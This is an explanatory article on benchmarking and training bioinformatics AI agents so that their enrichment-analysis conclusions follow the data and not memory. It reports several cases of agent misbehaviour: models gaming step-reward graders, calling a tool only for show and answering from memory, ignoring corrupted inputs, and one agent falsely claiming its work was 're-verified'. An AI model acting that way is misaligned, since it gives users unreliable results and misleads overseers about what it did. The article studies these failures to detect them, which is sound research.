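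Some benchmarks grade the process. Phylo is developing BiomniBench, in which graders assess how an agent handled the data, which methods it chose and how it reasoned. In an early 15-task trial, Biomni Lab scored 65.0 and a group of senior pharmaceutical scientists scored 68.5. Grading the process gives useful partial credit when an agent makes one mistake late in a sound analysis, but Zhang and Li's proof implies that it can't replace edited data.

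### Altered files in a published enrichment task

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ten bioinformatics tasks. In the one that involves enrichment, the agent compares three mouse models of Alzheimer's disease and reports which KEGG pathways they share.

Fa and colleagues made two altered versions of every task's inputs and ran GPT-5.2 once on each. In one version they corrupted a file the agent needed. In the other they added a decoy file that looked relevant but did not belong in the analysis.

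GPT-5.2 noticed the corruption in seven of the ten tasks but did not always stop. In three of the seven, it tried to work around the problem with other analyses or downloaded data. In another, it carried on until a program failed. The decoys misled it in two tasks. In one, it loaded every file with a certain ending, including the genome of an unrelated bacterium.

The Alzheimer's task was one of the three failures. Fa and colleagues had replaced the expression results for one mouse model with a table of constant values, which can't support any pathway, yet the agent continued as if the table were valid. It did ignore the decoy, a made-up table with randomised gene names and statistics.

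This is a published example of altered data in an enrichment task, but a single run is weak evidence of how often the failure occurs. The test also lacks a flip. Some of the corruption in the other tasks was easy to spot, such as sequence files with about 90% of the bases unreadable. Fa and colleagues point out that the more realistic danger is a file that loads normally but makes no biological sense.

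Completion rates would not have revealed the problem. BioAgent Bench's main score is the share of required steps an agent completes, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100%. The benchmark's AI grader prioritizes completing these steps over getting correct results.

### A worked item

In an invented benchmark item, a laboratory grows cells with very little oxygen and measures the expression of 12,000 genes, of which 300 show an increase. The item comes with a gene set library that includes "hypoxia response" (hypoxia is a shortage of oxygen) and "bile acid metabolism". Each of these two sets has 90 genes, all of them measured, and no gene is in both.

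If a set were unrelated to the experiment, an average of 90 × 300 / 12,000 = 2.25 of its genes would be among the 300. The 300 include 20 hypoxia genes and 2 bile acid genes. The hypergeometric test gives *p*-values of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 0.66, so hypoxia response is clearly enriched and bile acid metabolism is not.

The author then makes two more versions of the count matrix.

To reverse the answer, the author pairs each hypoxia gene with a bile acid gene and exchanges their measurements in every sample. The 20 rising rows that had hypoxia names now have bile acid names, and the two gene sets swap *p*-values. The total reads in each sample, the 12,000 measured genes and the length of the list stay the same.

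To remove the answer, the author shuffles all 12,000 gene names among the rows. The experiment still has 300 rising genes, but their names are now random. Each set should again overlap the list by about two genes. A set in the library can still come out significant by chance, so the author has to run the reference analysis on the new file and shuffle again if one does.

| Version | Hypoxia genes in the list | Bile acid genes in the list | Correct response |
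|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 2 | Hypoxia response |
| Measurements exchanged | 2 | 20 | Bile acid metabolism |
| Gene names shuffled | about 2 | about 2 | No enriched set |

The exchange also changes the results of any other gene sets that share members with these two, so the author needs to recalculate the whole reference table for each version.

The prompt is the same for every version: which gene sets in the library, if any, are over-represented among the genes whose expression rose? Each version runs in a fresh session, so the agent can't compare them. The agent gets one point for each correct response and passes the item only if all three are correct.

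| What the agent does | Original | Exchanged | Shuffled | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the test and reports the result | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Always names hypoxia response | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Always names the top-ranked set, significant or not | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Always reports no enrichment | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

Average scores would hide these differences. An agent that always recalls hypoxia and one that never finds anything would both score one third, and an agent that ignores significance would score two thirds.

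Requiring all three answers also limits how often an agent can pass by guessing. Suppose an agent ignores the files and names hypoxia response with probability *a*, bile acid metabolism with probability *b* and no set with probability *c*. The prompt never changes, so these probabilities are the same for every version, and the chance of passing is *a* × *b* × *c*. Since the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, the product is largest when each is one third, which gives 1/27, or 3.7%. An agent that always gives the same remembered answer never passes. Requiring a pass in two separate rounds lowers the limit to 1/729, or about 0.1%.

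#### Remembered gene sets

This limit applies only to agents that ignore the data. An agent that loads the count matrix but types in the hypoxia genes from memory could still pass.

The author can prevent this by replacing every gene name with a code in both the count matrix and the library, and giving the sets neutral names such as "set 17". The test works exactly as before because ORA depends only on which genes belong to which set. Codes also make the exchanged version fairer, because nobody has a prior reason to distrust a result about set 17.

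With codes, however, the item can't test whether the agent updates old gene symbols, finds a suitable library or interprets the result sensibly, so both the coded and named forms are worth running. The coded form shows whether the agent can do the analysis, and the difference between the two results shows how much the names interfere.

### Fixing the library, background and tolerance

In BioAgent Bench, Fa and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 four times on the unaltered Alzheimer's task, and the pathways it reported had a Jaccard index of only 0.16. In a separate task on differential expression in yeast, the index for the reported genes was 0.98. The Alzheimer's task is to report shared KEGG pathways, but the prompt does not specify the KEGG release, the background or a significance threshold. These omissions may explain the low agreement, though Fa and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and the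 two tasks differ in other ways. When a prompt leaves such choices open, grading against a single key can't distinguish a bad analysis from one that made different reasonable choices.

The simplest way to fix the library version is to supply the library as a file. If the agent has to download the gene sets, the prompt should name the release, and the benchmark's author should keep a copy in case it is withdrawn from the database.

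The background needs more thought because a benchmark may be meant to test whether the agent chooses it correctly. If so, the prompt can leave the choice to the agent, provided the data make the right background clear. In the worked item, the count matrix contains exactly the 12,000 measured genes.

But this item wouldn't catch a wrong background. An agent that used 20,000 genes instead would calculate an expected overlap of 90 × 300 / 20,000 = 1.35 hypoxia genes. The actual overlap of 20 would look even more significant, so the agent would still name the right set. Adding a third set with a borderline overlap can expose the error. Suppose another 90-gene set has five genes in the list. Its *p*-value is 0.075 with a background of 12,000 genes and 0.011 with 20,000. An agent with the wrong background is then likely to report a set that the correct analysis rejects, though the benchmark's author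 has to check that this remains true after correction for multiple tests.

Grading the numbers catches the mistake more directly. The agent should report four of them for each set:

- the size of the background (12,000);
- the number of selected genes (300);
- the number of set members in the background (90);
- the overlap (20 for hypoxia response).

A model has to open the file to get the first two. The third helps reveal a gene set typed from memory, because such a set would probably have 15 or 30 members.

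Tolerance is the amount by which a number may differ from the answer key. To set it, Li and Ho run plausible but wrong analyses, check that each gives a clearly different result, and choose limits that exclude the wrong results while accepting ordinary numerical variation.

In the worked item, the overlap is 8.9 times what chance would produce (20 / 2.25). Another sensible cut-off might select 340 genes, including 21 from the hypoxia set, for a ratio of 8.2. With the wrong background of 20,000 genes, the ratio is 14.8. Accepting ratios from 7 to 11 would allow the reasonable variation and reject the error. The number of selected genes would also need a tolerance, unless the prompt fixes the cut-off.

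The answer key should be computed from the finished data file. An author might plant 25 upregulated hypoxia genes in a simulation, but random noise may leave only 20 that pass the test for differential expression. The correct overlap is then 20, and an agent that reports it shouldn't lose marks because the author intended 25. Li and Ho grade against what a correct analysis can recover from the data, but when eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems, they still found some that broke this rule. In one case the key came from an incorrect version of a standard genetics method, and Li and Ho withdrew two other problems because of serious faults.

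### Adding lists with no enriched pathway

A benchmark in which every item has an enriched pathway rewards agents for always naming one. PathGround, for instance, builds every list from at least one known pathway. Adding null lists, which have no enriched set, can correct this. An author can make a null list by shuffling the gene names in a count matrix or by drawing 300 genes at random from the 12,000 measured.

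The random genes should be drawn from the measured ones. A list drawn from the whole genome would contain many genes that are silent in the tissue, and an agent could recognise it as artificial. Even a well-made random list may look odd to a model, as most of the random lists tested by Hu and colleagues did to GPT-4. Success on null lists therefore doesn't prove that an agent ran a test. Null lists are most informative when the same prompt is also used with data that contain a signal.

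The benchmark's author needs to run the reference analysis on each null list, because even a properly corrected test at a 5% false discovery rate may give a false positive in up to 5% of lists where nothing is enriched. For "no enriched set" to be the only correct answer, the author has to discard any list in which the reference analysis finds an enriched set.

A small number of null lists can't show that false claims are rare. Suppose an agent makes no false claims on 50 lists. If its true rate were 6%, it would still have a 0.94⁵⁰, or 4.5%, chance of this result. The 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence level would require 299 lists with no false claims.

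Null lists take almost no compute to make, so the main expense is running the agent. Ten datasets with five shuffles each would be better than fifty shuffles of one dataset with one prompt, which show how the agent behaves on that prompt but much less about how it behaves on other experiments.

### Piloting the items

Before release, an ordinary script that runs the reference analysis should pass every version of every item. If it fails any of them, the answer key or the files are wrong.

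The author then runs several models without the data, using a prompt that tells them to guess so that cautious models don't refuse. In the worked item, most models would presumably name hypoxia response. The author should still keep the item, because the exchanged version is a real test only if the original has an answer that models are likely to give from memory.

It would be more worrying if the model named bile acid metabolism without being given any data. Nothing about low oxygen suggests that pathway, so the prompt or the list of options must be revealing the answer. A second pilot can supply the files with the measurements blanked out. If the model gives different answers for the three versions, something in the file names, headers or row order reveals which version it has.

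Li and Ho also read the agents' logs from their pilots, looking for shortcuts and mismatches between the prompt and the grading. They checked that failures were spread over several decisions, because a problem on which every agent fails at the same step tests only that step. For an enrichment item, developers can see from the logs whether agents failed because they used the wrong background, mixed rising and falling genes or never ran the test. Only the last of these is a failure to compute, and a benchmark about memory should report it separately.

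## Giving an agent enrichment tools, and what changes

If an agent fails a benchmark because it never ran the enrichment test, the obvious remedy is to give it a tool that does. How much this helps depends on when the tool runs. Some systems let the model name a pathway and then check the name against databases. Others run the statistics first and give the model only the results. A general agent decides which tools to use. In all of these systems, the model may base its answer on the tool's output or merely present the output alongside the answer.

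### The model answers and databases check it

The NIH's *GeneAgent* starts from a plain list of gene symbols and works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 names a process for the genes and explains what they do, using the prompt by Hu and colleagues.
2. It turns the name into claims, for example that HRAS, KRAS and four other listed genes are involved in a certain kind of signalling.
3. A checking agent takes the gene symbols from each claim and looks them up. It can reach 18 databases through four interfaces. Two of these, g:Profiler and Enrichr, return the top five enriched terms for a group of genes. The others return facts about individual genes, such as their interactions.
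4. The checking agent compares the claim with what it found and marks it as supported, partially supported or refuted.
5. GPT-4 keeps or revises the name. The system then checks the explanation and the name again before writing the final version.

The developers tested this on 1,106 gene sets, of which 1,000 came from GO, 56 from MSigDB and 50 from groups of interacting proteins in cancer cells. The system produced 15,903 claims and checked nearly all of them. It marked 84% as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted, and gave no clear verdict on the other 7%. The claims without full support came from 794 gene sets, and the system revised its answer for 703 of those.

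The revisions improved the names modestly. For 76.9% of the gene sets, the revised name was closer in meaning to the correct one than 90% of 12,320 candidate terms were, compared with 74.5% for GPT-4 alone. With a stricter cut-off of 98%, the figures were about 61% and 54%. The checks therefore seem to have refined names that were already roughly right more often than they corrected wrong ones.

A test like this works only if the system can't look up the answer. For a gene set taken from GO, g:Profiler would return the set's own name. The developers therefore disconnected g:Profiler when they tested GO sets and removed the hallmark library from Enrichr when they tested MSigDB sets. This prevents direct lookup, but databases copy from one another, so a gene's record elsewhere may still include its GO annotations.

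In another experiment, the checking agent's tools don't look fully separated from the answer key. GPT-4 had to list enriched terms for the 56 MSigDB sets, and the key was g:Profiler's list of significant terms. When GPT-4 could read the checking agent's reports, 80.7% of its terms exactly matched the key, up from 56.0% without any gene descriptions. But the masking for MSigDB sets still let the agent query g:Profiler, so its reports could have contained terms from the key.

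Human reviewers checked 132 verdicts on claims from ten of the cancer protein sets and judged 92% of them correct. The reviewers assessed whether each verdict agreed with the evidence the system had retrieved, so a verdict based on incomplete evidence could count as correct. The paper's error analysis includes cases where the system rejected an accurate name because its databases covered too little, or accepted a wrong one after consulting an unsuitable database.

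This arrangement is good at catching false statements about genes but much weaker at showing what happened in an experiment, because the system never receives the measurements or the background. Suppose only two of the 60 interferon genes rose in the infected lung cells. A database would still correctly support the claim that these two genes belong to the interferon response.

### A test runs first and the model interprets it

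*Knowledge-guided Contextual Gene Set Analysis Using Large Language Models* (Wang, Day and colleagues, 2025) describes cGSA, a program that reverses the order by running enrichment before the language model. It takes a list of differentially expressed genes and a short description of the experiment. It splits the list into clusters of genes whose proteins are known to interact, runs ORA on each cluster with Enrichr, and keeps pathways with a p-value below 0.001. GPT-4o then drops the pathways that seem irrelevant to the experiment, chooses the most representative one for each cluster and gives it a relevance score.

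The model here works from computed results, so it has less opportunity to add a pathway that isn't in them. It can still add one, because it writes the final name and may merge several pathways into one.

Wang and colleagues tested cGSA on 102 gene lists from 31 published articles, averaging 914 genes each. The answer key was the pathways that each article had reported. cGSA returned an average of 14 pathways per list, while g:Profiler returned 683. The main score combined the share of returned pathways that were in the key with the share of the key that was returned. cGSA scored 0.878, about 30% better than g:Profiler.

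A list of 14 enriched terms is easier to read than a list of 683. But of the methods compared, only cGSA received a description of the experiment. The answer key also consists of pathways that researchers chose to write about, so a model can score well by naming the pathways that papers on melanoma usually mention. cGSA did about equally well on articles from 2024 and from earlier years, which suggests that GPT-4o was not simply recalling the individual articles. It could still have relied on general knowledge of each disease.

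The scoring was also lenient. Two names counted as a match if their similarity was at least 0.5, so "focal adhesion" and "axon guidance", which the paper gives as an example of a poor match, would count with a similarity of 0.57. Two experts who compared the pathways by hand gave cGSA a similar score (0.850), so the cut-off may be reasonable on average, but they marked only cGSA's pathways, not g:Profiler's.

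cGSA's enrichment statistics have problems that no language model can repair afterwards. cGSA sends Enrichr a cluster of genes and a library, but no background of measured genes. It also clusters genes by known interactions, which makes significance easier to reach. Among 914 randomly chosen genes, some will work together, and once cGSA puts them in one cluster, they will look enriched for the function they share.

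One experiment in the paper comes close to testing whether the output follows the data. The researchers gave cGSA 100 GO gene sets, each with the definition of its GO term as the context. They then replaced half or all of the genes with random ones but left the definition unchanged.

| Genes supplied | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| Original set | 8.31 |
| Half random | 6.79 |
| All random | 0.64 |

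The score fell sharply even though the context still pointed to the original process. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4o's own confidence barely changed when the genes were replaced with random ones. The prompts differed, but the results probably differed because random genes produce few significant pathways, which leaves the model little to choose from.

This amounts to a withdrawal without a flip. A flip would pair the genes of one process with the description of another, which is harder for cGSA because the model uses the description to discard results. If a laboratory describes its experiment as a virus infection but the data point to bile acid metabolism, the filter may remove the most interesting finding. A user can guard against this by keeping the full enrichment table alongside the filtered one.

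*Gene Set Function Discovery with LLM-Based Agents and Knowledge Retrieval* (Veizaga, Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes Discovera, an agent that combines enrichment programs with a literature search. The paper illustrates it with one example, on endometrial cancer, which cannot show how often the agent's conclusions are right.

### The agent chooses its own tools

A general agent may use a ready-made program, write its own code or do neither. *Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy* (Qiu, Lyra and Goecks, 2026) compares the first two options. Galaxy is a web platform that offers thousands of analysis programs and records every step a user runs.

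Four agents attempted 160 bioinformatics tasks, using the same agent software but different models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the Sol and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. Each agent did every task three times through Galaxy and three times by writing its own code, for 3,840 runs. Ten tasks came from Galaxy's own workflows, and the rest came from BixBench-Verified-50 and CompBioBench.

| Tasks | With Galaxy | With the agent's own code |
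|---|---|---|
| Galaxy workflows (10) | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| BixBench-Verified-50 (50) | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| CompBioBench (100) | 87.0% | 86.7% |

Weighted by the number of tasks, the averages are 87.9% and 87.4%, a difference of less than one task in 160.

The result suggests that these models write analysis code well enough that ready-made programs no longer make them more accurate. It also shows that agents can operate a large platform built for people without losing accuracy. The two conditions overlapped, however, because the agents using Galaxy also wrote small tools of their own in about 30% to 40% of tasks. Agents in both conditions could run an analysis, so the comparison does not measure how well they would have done from memory.

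Even if an agent's own script were as accurate as a fixed program, there would be other reasons to prefer the program for enrichment. Unlike a script the agent has just written, a published program has a version number, and other people have found its faults, as Ziemann and colleagues did for clusterProfiler. Qiu and colleagues also argue that Galaxy's interface makes it easier for scientists to see what an agent did. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether scientists caught more mistakes.

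Many of the wrong answers came from missing knowledge combined with technical errors. In one task, agents had to find the odd one out among ten sequence files. Most failed because they did not think of a useful analysis, and the analyses they did run were poorly set up. Adding tools does not help when an agent cannot tell which one the problem needs.

### A tool that fetches the same data every time

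Specialised tools made a much larger difference to data retrieval. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an article Anthropic published in June, describes VirBench, a benchmark of 120 requests for virus sequences from NCBI Virus. Researchers use this public collection to track outbreaks and design diagnostic tests. One request is for Ebola sequences from human patients in Africa between January and June 2014, above a minimum length and with few unreadable bases.

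Working on their own, six agents averaged between 16.9% and 91.3% accuracy. They often stopped partway through a large set of results or applied a filter wrongly. The same agent could also give very different answers to the same request. In three attempts at the Ebola request, which should return 266 sequences, Claude Sonnet 4 found 106, 15 and 5.

Such errors affect the biological conclusions. Researchers built family trees from these sequences to estimate when the outbreak's viruses last shared an ancestor. The correct data gave January 2014, while one of the incomplete sets gave 1922. Another incomplete set looked reasonable but lacked every sequence from Guinea, which moved the date to April.

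The team then gave the agents *gget virus*, a program that performs the whole retrieval in a fixed way. According to scverse's documentation, the program applies some filters on the database's servers and others locally, fetches large results in batches until they are complete, saves the sequences with their metadata, and writes a log. With this tool, every agent exceeded 90% accuracy, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.7%. Most of the variation between runs and most of the gap between models disappeared.

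The same team wrote the benchmark and the tool, so the tool suits the benchmark. Anthropic and OpenAI provided the tokens for running the models, according to HPI, the German institute whose researcher Ferdous Nasri led the work. Still, the improvement is hard to dismiss because it is large and consistent across models from different companies.

Luebbert expects the accuracy benefit to shrink, perhaps to nothing, as models learn to handle awkward databases. GPT-5.5 was already at the top of the accuracy range for models not given the tool. In one of its 360 runs, it found *gget virus* by itself, and that run gave its only correct answer to that request. If the accuracy benefit disappeared, the remaining advantages of the tool would be cost and a record that people can check.

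Downloading a gene set is a similar task, since a pathway has a definite list of members in a given release. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent of VirBench on GO, KEGG and Reactome. It seems worth doing, because the ToolUniverse audit confirmed silent failures in calls to KEGG and Reactome.

### Higher accuracy does not show that the answer follows the data

A retrieval tool returns the answer directly, so an agent has little opportunity to replace it with something it remembers. With enrichment analysis, the agent has to write a conclusion from a table of pathways, and it can get that conclusion wrong even when the table is correct.

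The studies of GeneAgent, Galaxy and *gget virus* all measured accuracy on unedited data. An agent that called its tools but ignored their output could have earned some of the same scores on questions whose answers it knew. cGSA's random gene sets are better evidence, but they test only what happens when the signal disappears.

Zhang and Li's experiments provide the most direct comparison. Claude Sonnet 5 followed 67% of the flips in Biomni, the biomedical agent, and 52% in Claude Code. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, because Biomni ran each question only once and its 67% is 12 flips out of 18, but the gap might also reflect a real benefit of the specialised agent.

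Even if the gap is real, an agent with biomedical tools still failed to follow a third of the flips. Running the three versions of the hypoxia item through each arrangement would take little effort and would show how much the order of the steps matters, but nobody seems to have done it.

### Designing an enrichment tool

Existing environments differ in how much they prescribe. *LabFactory* (2026) gives an agent reusable procedures for enrichment and for matching gene identifiers, guidance on choosing a background, and gene sets stored offline. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a simulated biobank for training and testing agents, offers no analysis tools apart from a helper for reading genetic data. The agent has to write Python programs, which the environment runs and records. *Process-Reward Tactic Evolution for Long-Horizon Bioinformatics Workflows* (2026) requires the agent to submit a working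 Galaxy workflow along with its conclusions and a trace of the run.

An enrichment tool can be stricter than any of these, because the analysis has only a few inputs. For the infected lung cells, the agent would give the tool the count matrix, the list of 300 genes, and the name and release of the gene set library. The tool would take the background from the matrix, so the agent could not forget it or enter the wrong one. If a user has only a gene list, the tool should require a background file and stop if there isn't one, never defaulting to the whole genome.

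For each gene set, the result would contain the four gene counts a reader needs (here 12,000 measured, 300 selected, 60 in the set and 24 in both) and the corrected p-value. It would also contain the number of sets tested and an identifier for the run. The agent would then have to cite a run identifier for every pathway in its report.

The case for these features varies from solid evidence to common sense.

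| Feature | What it should prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool fetches complete gene sets from a named release | Gene sets typed from memory or only partly downloaded | Tested for virus sequences, but not for gene sets |
| The tool requires a background | A silent default to the whole genome | Studies have measured the harm from a wrong background, but not whether this requirement reduces it in agents' work |
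| Failures and missing data produce an explicit error | Silent fallback | Agents fabricated fewer answers after an explicit denial than after partial data |
| Each reported pathway cites a run | A remembered pathway presented as a finding | Apparently untested |
| Genes and gene sets have neutral codes until the test is complete | A preference for familiar pathways | Zhang and Li tested codes on single-cell questions, but not in an enrichment tool |

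An explicit error needs enough detail for the agent to act on. If the error says "Received 100 of 200 genes for this pathway", the agent can try again, but an empty list doesn't show whether the pathway has no members or the name was wrong. For the same reason, a successful result should state how many genes the tool expected and how many it received.

The run identifier is useful only if a program checks it. An agent could cite a genuine run and still report a pathway that ranked 40th in the table. The program should retrieve the record, find the pathway and compare its overlap and p-value with those in the report. It should also list the runs that the agent did not cite, because an agent could try ten thresholds, report only the best result and cite that run accurately without disclosing the other nine.

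An agent can still ignore the tool and write its own script, as agents in the Galaxy comparison often did alongside the ready-made programs. Sometimes this is the right choice, for example when genes had unequal chances of entering the list. Its script is acceptable in the report if it runs in the same recorded environment and also receives an identifier.

### Training agents in these environments

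Developers can also train a model to use tools well. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early framework for this, of the same name, with five environments. Each environment has tools, a collection of problems and a reward. In one, the agent uses biologists' software for planning cloning experiments to answer questions about DNA sequences. In another, it searches scientific papers to answer multiple-choice questions.

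The developers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in two stages. The model first learned to imitate successful runs by a larger model. In the second stage, called expert iteration, it attempted the problems itself, and the developers retrained it only on the runs that earned enough reward, then repeated the cycle.

The small model solved 1% of the DNA problems before training. After training, its most common answer from 32 attempts was right for 86% of them. On the literature questions, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 30% to 72%. The test questions had never been online, so the model could not have memorised them.

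The two environments differ in how much memory can help. In one, the model has to use the tools, because it cannot remember how many pieces an enzyme will cut a newly supplied DNA sequence into. In the other, it may remember the finding from a published paper or rule out the wrong options, and it gets the same reward as if it had used the tools.

#### What a reward for the final answer teaches

Suppose an agent in training computes its answer in half its runs and recalls it in the rest. Its computed answers are right 60% of the time because it still often misuses the tools. Its recalled answers are right 80% of the time because the problems come from well-known studies. Out of 100 runs, 30 with computed answers and 40 with recalled answers earn the reward. If the agent learns to imitate those 70 runs, it will compute its answer in only 43% of the next batch.

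In general, if *r*c and *r*r are the success rates of computing and recalling, each round changes the odds of computing by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × *r*c / *r*r.

Here the factor is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and after eight rounds the agent computes in just 9% of its runs. (This assumes fixed success rates. With practice, the agent would get better at computing, but it gets less practice as it computes less.)

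Suppose the training set contains the original, exchanged and shuffled versions of each dataset. A recalled answer that is right for the original is wrong for the other two, so the success rate of recall drops to about 27%. If computing still works 60% of the time, the factor becomes 2.25, and after three rounds the agent computes in 92% of its runs. The two cases use the same reward and differ only in their training data.

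The numbers are invented, but real training runs show both tendencies. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) covers Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle requires no recalled facts, and reinforcement learning increased the average number of tool calls per attempt from below one to about one while accuracy improved.

By contrast, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Gene-R1*, trained small models to reason step by step about the function a gene set shares. The models matched commercial ones on 1,508 gene sets. This is useful for summarising what is known about some genes, but a model can succeed at this task without any experimental data, so such training gives an agent no incentive to open a data file.

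#### Rewards for individual steps

Another approach is to reward good steps as well as correct answers. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) found that this can go wrong. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer general-knowledge questions by searching Freebase, a large database of facts about people, places and other things. They tried seven reward designs and recorded how often a correct answer appeared in the search results.

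| What the training rewarded | Correct answers | Correct answers found with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer and well-formed, relevant steps | 32.5% | 0.03% |
| The final answer and varied searches that returned something | 38.4% | 3.8% |
| The same, plus using a retrieved item in the answer (best point) | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| The varied-search reward, after retraining on the model's own successful searches | 40.0% | 5.8% |

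With the reward for well-formed steps, the model learned to search exactly once per question, always with the command that never returned an empty result, and then answer from memory. Removing the tool made no measurable difference to its success. An enrichment agent trained this way might run a quick ORA in every session and then name a pathway from memory, regardless of the result.

Rewarding the model for using a retrieved item worked for 250 training steps, but accuracy fell to zero within the next 50. Sun and Kazakov think the model had learned to make one search, copy anything from the result and stop. Replacing empty results with written error messages did not prevent the collapse, but requiring two different successful searches before giving this reward did, for as long as those runs lasted.

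These results are for one small model and one deliberately unhelpful search tool. The measure may also miss answers that the searches helped with indirectly, since the retrained model in the last row succeeded less often without the tool. But the first row shows that neither accuracy nor the number of tool calls indicates where an answer came from.

A reward can also depend on whether each step is scientifically valid. *SciencePRM* (Ma, 2026), a student project at Stanford, tried this with a 14-billion-parameter model on real gene expression data. The model had to report results such as how many genes differed significantly between two groups. Ma compared three rewards. The first depended only on the final answer. The second added points if the code ran and used the data. The third also depended on the method, including whether the model had normalised the counts, corrected for multiple tests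 and reported only values that appeared in its output.

After training, the model solved 39% of the test problems with the final-answer reward, 33% with the checks on method and 21% with the checks that its code ran. But on a separate benchmark that grades the analysis itself, models trained with the checks on method met about half of the criteria, while the one trained only on final answers met 25%.

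Step rewards help on hard problems because the model can still learn from them when every attempt fails. A final-answer reward gives it nothing to learn from in that case, which occurred in more than a third of Ma's training steps. But models can also learn to exploit step rewards. In one version, a second language model scored the steps using the method in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026). Success reached 53% after 20 training steps, then fell to 36% as the model learned to exploit the scoring. All of these figures are rough because there were 24 test problems and results varied widely between repeated runs.

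*PertMind* (2026), which trains a model to predict how genes respond to drugs, limits such gaming by how it weights the rewards. The model earns extra points for predicting related pathway changes, but never enough for a wrong final answer to outscore a correct one. The drawback is that a correct answer that was guessed or remembered always outscores a careful analysis that ends in a mistake.

A step reward also cannot guarantee that the steps led to the conclusion. An agent can normalise the counts, use the right background, correct for every test and then search a table of 200 pathways for the one it already expected. Every step is valid, and every number it reports appears in the output. Training on edited data fixes this problem because the expected pathway is then sometimes wrong. Simulated data such as those in *DrugTargetWorld* can do the same if they include some effects that aren't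 in textbooks.

### Models trained to remember less

A more drastic option is to keep the facts out of the model. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (July 2026), Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. A name kept the same placeholder within a document but not across documents, so the model could learn how sentences and arguments work without learning facts about particular entities. For comparison, they trained otherwise identical models on the ordinary text.

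The method removed most of the model's memory of facts. On a test of factual recall, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 27.3% to 2.1%. But when a supplied passage contained the answer, the model with placeholders did better than the ordinary one.

The researchers then let both models decide whether to search Wikipedia before answering. These are the results for Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

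| | Ordinary model | Model trained with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Used the search tool | 41% | 56% |
| Answered correctly | 38.2% | 44.9% |
| Gave an unsupported answer | 21.5% | 13.2% |

Results on two other sets of questions showed the same pattern. Because the two models had the same design and amount of training, this is unusually direct evidence that stored knowledge can make a model less likely to look things up. However, both models were tiny by current standards, and the tasks involved neither biology nor data analysis. Some unsupported answers also remained.

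Such a model could run the enrichment test on the infected lung cells, but it would lack the background knowledge that an interferon response is normal in a virus infection, or that pancreatic juice is an odd thing to find in a study of cancer proteins. Gene codes are a reversible version of the same idea. An ordinary model can work with codes while it runs the test and commits to a result, and then get the names back to explain what the result means.

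## Checking a finished enrichment report

A scientist or reviewer who receives an enrichment report usually did not control how the agent worked. They must decide from the text, and perhaps the data and the log, whether the agent computed the pathways it names. Some checks take a minute, while the most demanding requires running the agent again. A report can fail the quick checks even when the agent did compute its results, so a failure is usually a reason to look further.

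An agent's claim that it has verified its report doesn't show that the report is correct. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write research papers, one agent listed the files in its folder and then declared its paper "finished and manually re-verified". The listing showed only that the files existed, not whether their contents were correct.

### Read what the report states

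The report should state the selected genes, the background, the gene set library and its release, the statistical test and the multiple-testing correction. *BioInsight* (2026), a system of agents for biomedical research, lists the organism, the significance threshold, the correction method and whether gene order matters. It also states that the analysis excludes GO annotations that no curator has reviewed. Excluding them makes many gene sets smaller, so two correct analyses can give different sizes for the same GO term.

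A reported background of 11,874 measured genes is more informative than the phrase "hypergeometric test with Benjamini–Hochberg correction", because a reader can compare the number with the data file. A model can write the stock phrase without running anything, so a complete description of the method doesn't show that the agent ran a test. An agent that leaves out these details didn't necessarily answer from memory, since most human-written analyses omit them too.

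The background is the worst thing to leave out, because without it nobody can recompute the p-value. De Oliveira and colleagues want authors to report it even when the whole genome is a reasonable choice.

### Recompute the p-value

Researchers checked human-written papers in this way long before agents wrote any. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. GRIM flags averages that are impossible for the stated sample size, and statcheck recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. When researchers ran statcheck on about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers, they found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers.

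An ORA p-value needs only four counts. As an illustration, suppose a report claims that 20 of 300 selected genes belong to a 90-gene set, with a background of 12,000 genes and *p* = 0.03. These are the counts of the hypoxia set in the benchmark item, which was clearly enriched. One line of R gives the exact p-value:

`phyper(19, 90, 11910, 300, lower.tail = FALSE)`

The number 11,910 is the count of background genes outside the set. The first number is 19 because the function returns the probability of an overlap *larger* than the number entered. The answer is 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the reported p-value is nearly 600 billion times too large.

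Small differences are common. Typing 20 instead of 19 would make the p-value about 12 times too small, and different enrichment programs can disagree by several orders of magnitude on the same gene list. This gap is almost 12 orders of magnitude, so something in the report is wrong, but that doesn't mean the agent invented the number.

| Possible explanation | p-value it would give | Could it explain 0.03? |
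|---|---|---|
| The report gives the corrected p-value | at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 10,000 gene sets | no |
| The program uses a more cautious version of the test | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | no |
| The program dropped unannotated genes from the background and the list | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | no |
| The background was really about 2,050 genes | 0.03 | yes |
| The overlap was really 6 genes | 0.025 | yes |
| The p-value comes from a ranking test | the counts cannot determine it | yes |
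| The number belongs to another pathway or is a setting | any | yes |
| The agent invented the number | any | yes |

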